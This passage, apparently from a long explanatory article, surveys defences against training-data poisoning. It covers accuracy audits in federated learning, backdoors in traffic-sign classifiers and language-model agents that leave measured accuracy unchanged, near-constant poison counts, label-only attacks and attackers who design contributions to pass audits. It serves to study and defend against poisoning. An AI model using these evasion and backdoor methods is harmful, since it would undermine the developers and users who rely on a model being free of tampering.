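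With 40% of clients malicious, the system identified every attacker and excluded no honest client, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The data were only mildly uneven (α = 1), and the attackers swapped the labels of all ten classes. Rahman and colleagues did not test more uneven data, and they acknowledge that the server might be unable to tell attackers from honest clients with very skewed data or accidental labelling errors.

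The system also never resets its count of violations, so isolated failures eventually add up. An honest client with an independent 3% chance of a violation in each round would have about a 55% chance of reaching six violations within 200 rounds. Counting only recent violations would avoid this, but an attacker could then spread out its attacks.

### An audit set that covers every group

Some honest contributors score badly because the audit set has few examples of the kind of data they contribute. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare disease. An audit set of 200 patients would contain about two of them, so a hospital whose data taught the model to recognise the disease perfectly could raise measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point. A small loss of accuracy on other patients would hide the benefit. The operator could add more patients with the disease to the audit set and score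 them separately.

At 90% accuracy, a standard error of five percentage points requires 36 examples per group. Twenty groups would need 720 examples, which may be feasible if the operator knows what the groups are. In federated learning, the contributors might be the only ones who know. They could supply the audit examples, but an attacker could then supply false ones.

The test set also has to stay current. *RIFLE* (Arefijamal, Ahmadlou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server with old test data can mistake a client with new kinds of data for an attacker. It instead compares clients' predictions with the server's on shared public examples, without checking them against labels. When CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, was divided unevenly among clients, this method wrongly flagged 7% of honest clients, compared with 23% for a rival method, FedBary. The experiment did not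 measure how much newer or more varied test data would improve an accuracy audit.

Better coverage in the audit set helps when the set lacks a kind of data that a contributor has, but not when the contributor's update makes the model worse at everything else. It would not have solved the one-digit problem, because the audit set already contained every digit in equal numbers.

### Review and temporary suspension

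A person can look for an innocent explanation before the operator excludes anyone. In the example with 39 rejected messages, a reviewer would read only those 39 instead of all 1,000. If the reviewer correctly judged 90% of the attacks and 90% of the honest messages, about nine attacks and three honest messages would remain rejected, which would raise the share of attacks among rejections from 26% to 75%.

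The reviewer needs to check whether the message looks like an attempt to manipulate the filter, as well as whether its label is correct, because the attack emails in the SpamBayes experiments were correctly labeled as spam. In federated learning, the reviewer can't see the training data. The operator could ask a suspected hospital which patients it treats or request a few sample records, but the records might be private and a dishonest hospital could invent its answers.

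Abed and colleagues propose automatic checks and milder penalties instead. Their system compares the size and direction of participants' updates and doesn't measure accuracy. A participant whose updates repeatedly look unusual is suspended for five rounds, and the suspension doubles after each further offence. Permanent exclusion requires proof from the system's records, for example that someone submitted a copy of another participant's update. A participant can also challenge a rejection, which forces the validator to disclose the data behind its vote.

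On the uneven tissue images, this system temporarily suspended four of the 80 honest participants. It suspended only eight of the 20 attackers, while each of the accuracy audits suspended 12. But it kept checking every update from the remaining attackers, and it blocked more than 90% of poisoned updates in the two simplest attacks. It blocked fewer than 10% in each of the other three, which come from earlier papers and are designed to resemble honest updates.

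## Attacks that leave measured accuracy unchanged

An accuracy audit can reject a contribution only if it lowers the model's score on the audit set. An attack that changes the model's answers only on other inputs leaves that score unchanged, so no cut-off can distinguish the attacked model from a clean one, however carefully the operator retrains, averages and calibrates. The focused attack on SpamBayes mostly escaped RONI because the targeted email was not in the audit set.

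### A backdoored model with a normal score

A backdoor can leave measured accuracy unchanged because ordinary examples don't contain its trigger. The next table uses invented numbers for the traffic-sign classifier that mistakes stop signs with a yellow sticker for speed-limit signs.

| Signs | Number | Clean model correct | Backdoored model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 100 | 97 | 97 |
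| Speed-limit signs | 400 | 384 | 384 |
| Other signs | 500 | 479 | 479 |
| **Whole audit set** | **1,000** | **96%** | **96%** |
| Stop signs with the sticker (not in the audit set) | 100 | 95 | 2 |

Testing on a million ordinary signs would measure both models' accuracy more precisely, but the two scores would still be equal. Adding signs with the sticker would expose the backdoor, but the operator would have to guess the trigger first. A random audit set is unlikely to reveal the backdoor by chance. If one sign in 10,000 happened to have such a sticker, a random set of 1,000 signs would have a 90% chance of containing none, and a single one would lower the backdoored model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

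Real backdoors can leave measured accuracy almost unchanged. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on web text and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. Poison made up 0.1% of the web text, and all later training data were clean. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all the training, the poisoned agents got the first part of a command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent.

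These scores give no reason to reject the poisoned models. But with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent took the attacker's chosen action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. It never took that action on the ordinary command-line test.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned data an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption an attacker needs more poisoned data for a larger model.

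The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, regardless of the model's size. The intended backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers trained each combination of model size and document count three times with different random seeds. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size.

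The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training data when each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the main setting in the experiment.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share poisoned | One poisoned token in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
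| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the data, as an earlier study assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken 260 million tokens, more than 600 times as many as it actually took.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later, much smaller training stage that turns a language model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The backdoored assistants did about as well on standard tests as assistants fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

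Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage survive realistic later training. Hu and colleagues tested this and found that the backdoor survived. The trigger still sometimes worked on their largest model when poison made up 0.0005% of its 100 billion training tokens, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 2025 experiment. With 0.1% poison, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest.

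Other evidence suggests that poison can have less effect on larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This result may differ from the earlier evidence because the bias has no special trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning may partly overwrite such a bias, whereas clean data may contain nothing that corrects the response to a rare trigger.

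An accuracy audit would also have trouble detecting the biased models, because the question of which carmaker a model should prefer has no correct answer to put in an audit set. Text that causes such bias could plausibly reach a training set. Graf and colleagues estimate that an outsider could use public comment sections to insert text into about 0.13% of the documents in a large web crawl, even after typical filtering. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up about half that share of one recent training set.

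### Checking an audit by retraining

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack that changes only the labels, not the images, as an attacker working as an annotator might do. Changing 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 made a model classify 99.7% of truck images containing the attacker's trigger as deer.

This attack did lower ordinary accuracy, from 92.6% to 89.5%. If one annotator had supplied all the false labels, retraining without that annotator's work might reveal the three-point loss. But if 100 annotators had supplied 15 false labels each, each annotator would account for only about 0.03 points on average, and measuring so small an effect would take a very large audit set.

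The researchers' best audit on unsuspecting attackers checks the labels before training:

1. Run every image through a public image model that learned without labels. This gives a list of numbers, called features, that the false labels cannot have influenced.
2. Average the features of all the images with the same label, then recalculate the average without the 20% of images furthest from it.
3. Treat an image as suspicious if it matches another class's average better than its own.
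4. Delete the most suspicious images and train the classifier on the rest.

Dey and Islam retrain the model after the audit to test how well the audit worked, not to judge each example as RONI does. They measure both ordinary accuracy and how often the backdoor still works. They compare their method with Confident Learning, a standard way to find labelling errors, and SPECTRE, which looks for poison in the features of a model trained on the poisoned data. The table gives the results for trucks and deer.

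| Defence | Images deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Confident Learning | 2,981 | 91.5% | 51.3% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| The researchers' audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |

An operator who went by ordinary accuracy would prefer Confident Learning to SPECTRE and leave about half of the attack in place. The researchers could see the difference only because they knew the trigger. An operator who retrains without knowing it can measure the ordinary accuracy in the third column but not the values in the fourth.

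Detection scores were also misleading. In an attack that made the classifier label dogs with the trigger as cats, Confident Learning ranked the images slightly better overall, scoring 0.959 against 0.951 for the researchers' audit, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a random one. But the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the researchers' audit. The detection score measures the ranking of all 50,000 images, but the operator deletes only the few thousand at the top.

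Dey and Islam therefore warn against calling data clean because an audit produced a high detection score. In their view, their results show that this confidence is mistaken.

The results are also relevant to the surprise rule, which tests new labels against a model that may already have learned from poison. To catch 90% of the false labels in the truck attack, a similar test based on the poisoned classifier's own loss would have deleted 14,382 correctly labelled images, while the audit with independent features would have deleted 69. Auditing and then training took about 1.08 times as long as training once, compared with twice as long for SPECTRE, which first has to train a model on the poisoned data.

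The experiments covered one set of images, one type of classifier and one trigger that worked reliably. The public image model was very good at telling these kinds of images apart, so the audit might do worse on medical scans or satellite images.

### Poison generated to look legitimate

Poisoned data can also evade defences that check for unusual model parameters. In *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed a GAN that produces vague images, which keep the general character of a client's real data but contain enough noise to harm a model trained on them. Several existing defences cannot easily distinguish the resulting models from those of honest clients.

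This attack is indiscriminate, so it does reduce the shared model's accuracy. With 20% malicious clients and evenly distributed data, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.9% on Fashion-MNIST and from 55.7% to 42.4% on CIFAR-100. But a server with no expected accuracy for comparison may not detect a two-point loss, and the loss doesn't show which clients caused it. Scoring each client's own model might identify them, but Sun and colleagues compared their countermeasure only with methods that analyse parameters or updates.

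Their countermeasure uses a side effect of the attack. Images from one generator tend to resemble each other, so a client that keeps training on them sends unusually similar models from round to round. The server looks for this consistency:

1. Save the models that each client sends over 80 rounds, and reduce each model to a point on a plane that preserves as much of the variation as possible.
2. For each client, find the centre of its points and their average distance from that centre, called the footprint.
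3. Calculate normal values from a trusted client and any clients that closely resemble it. The server can act as the trusted client by training a model itself.
4. Remove clients whose centre or footprint is too far from normal.

In one test with 20 clients, the four attackers had footprints between 0.9 and 1.4, while the honest clients' footprints ranged from 3.3 to 8.3. The attackers' centres looked normal, so checking only the centres would have missed them.

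Over ten runs on Fashion-MNIST, the method found an average of 3.9 of the four attackers. A defence that reduces models to points in the same way but looks for outliers found 0.6, and another that uses a different reduction found 0.2. Removing the attackers brought accuracy back to 87.9%, almost its level without an attack. The averages do not count the honest clients that the method wrongly removed, and these tests used evenly distributed data. An honest client whose data hardly vary might also send very similar models.

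The method also depends on the attacker using the same generator throughout. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who varied the generator or adapted to the defence would be much harder to catch.

### Attackers who know the cut-off

An attacker who knows how an audit works can design contributions that score just above the cut-off. Collinge and colleagues argue that a defence is still useful because it forces attackers to use subtler methods and keep them up for longer.

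For indiscriminate attacks, this argument can be made exact. Suppose the operator tests each contribution on a model that already includes everything accepted so far, and accepts it if measured accuracy falls by no more than *c*. The total fall is the sum of the individual falls, so after *k* accepted contributions

total fall in measured accuracy ≤ *k* × *c*

If *c* is half a percentage point, an attacker needs at least 20 accepted contributions to reduce accuracy from 90% to 80%. This gives the operator time to compare the current model with an older one, notice the decline, and go back to the older model.

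This limit does not apply if the operator tests each contribution separately on the same starting data, as RONI does. Contributions that look harmless individually may then do great damage together, as in the "invoice" example.

The argument also fails for targeted attacks that have no effect on the audit set. Neither the individual contributions nor all of them together lower measured accuracy, so the attacker doesn't have to weaken the attack or spread it out to pass the audit. Separate scores for each class can reveal an attack on one small class, but not a backdoor or an attack on one future email.

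Targeted attackers have to compromise if the audit checks something the attack needs to change. The surprise rule stopped the attack on 6s and 9s because it relied on labels to which the model gave low probability. Dey and Islam tested the same idea by giving an attacker their audit's scoring code and letting the attacker choose only labels that would pass.

The results depended on how similar the two classes were. When the researchers checked each image's label against those of its nearest neighbours, no truck image could pass as a deer, so avoiding detection reduced the attack's success from 99.9% to 0.2%. But 265 dog images could pass as cats, so the attacker could stay hidden with a somewhat weaker attack.

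An attacker who knows the audit can also reverse the ranking of defences. The audit based on class averages did best against attackers who ignored it, but in the dog and cat test it caught only 1.4% of the false labels chosen to evade it. The neighbour check did worse in the earlier comparisons but caught 58.5% of the same labels. These figures may overstate the audits' robustness, because the attacker chose which images to relabel but did not redesign the whole attack around the audit.

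### Whether retraining audits are practical for large language models

A leave-one-out audit of a large language model could be unaffordable even if it covered only the major suppliers of data. With 20 suppliers, it would need 20 more full training runs. Much of the data also comes from millions of websites that don't fit neatly into 20 groups.

Training on small samples, as RONI does, would not solve the problem. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor, but 100 were too few. A random 1% of the training data would contain only two or three of the 250, so a model trained on it would probably have no backdoor even though the full model did. Sampling whole suppliers instead of single documents could keep the poisoned documents together, but the audit would still need to test the model with the trigger.

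Filtering the data takes less computation than retraining, but a filter has to be extremely accurate. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe the auditing of training data as significantly underdeveloped. They consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poison. To get 420,000 poisoned tokens past the filter, an attacker would have to supply 420 million, which is only 0.00042% of the data. Banerjee and Aarne's own figure is 0.00029%, because they assume shorter documents.

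This calculation applies the 2025 result to a model nearly 400 times as large as any in that experiment. It also assumes that the filter misses poisoned documents at random, though a filter that catches one may catch others like it. The calculation leaves out the clean text that the filter might wrongly reject. If it rejected 1% of that text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne say the main open problems include detecting disguised poison and building filters that work at this scale without discarding too much good data.

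Retraining is more realistic for the later stages of training, which use far less data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) takes an unwanted behaviour already found in a 7-billion-parameter model and ranks the 378,000 examples from one such stage by how likely they are to have caused it. The ranking cost between $30 and $500, depending on the method. The researchers then changed the suspect data and retrained from a saved copy of the model, so they didn't have to repeat the earlier stages.

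A developer could use a saved copy in the same way to audit each supplier of fine-tuning data. Outsiders usually can't, because few developers release the data and saved models required for the test. The test also can't remove poison from the web text used in the first stage of training, because the saved copy has already learned from it. Graf and colleagues note that fixing a model poisoned at that stage may require retraining it from scratch.

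Even an operator who can afford retraining needs a test that shows the bad behaviour, and inspecting the data may not provide one. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data in *Phantom Transfer* that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. They recommend also auditing the trained model and examining its internal workings. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that testing a model's answers alone will uncover backdoors, and consider examining its internals more promising. But they warn that this is expensive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that attackers could design backdoors to evade it.
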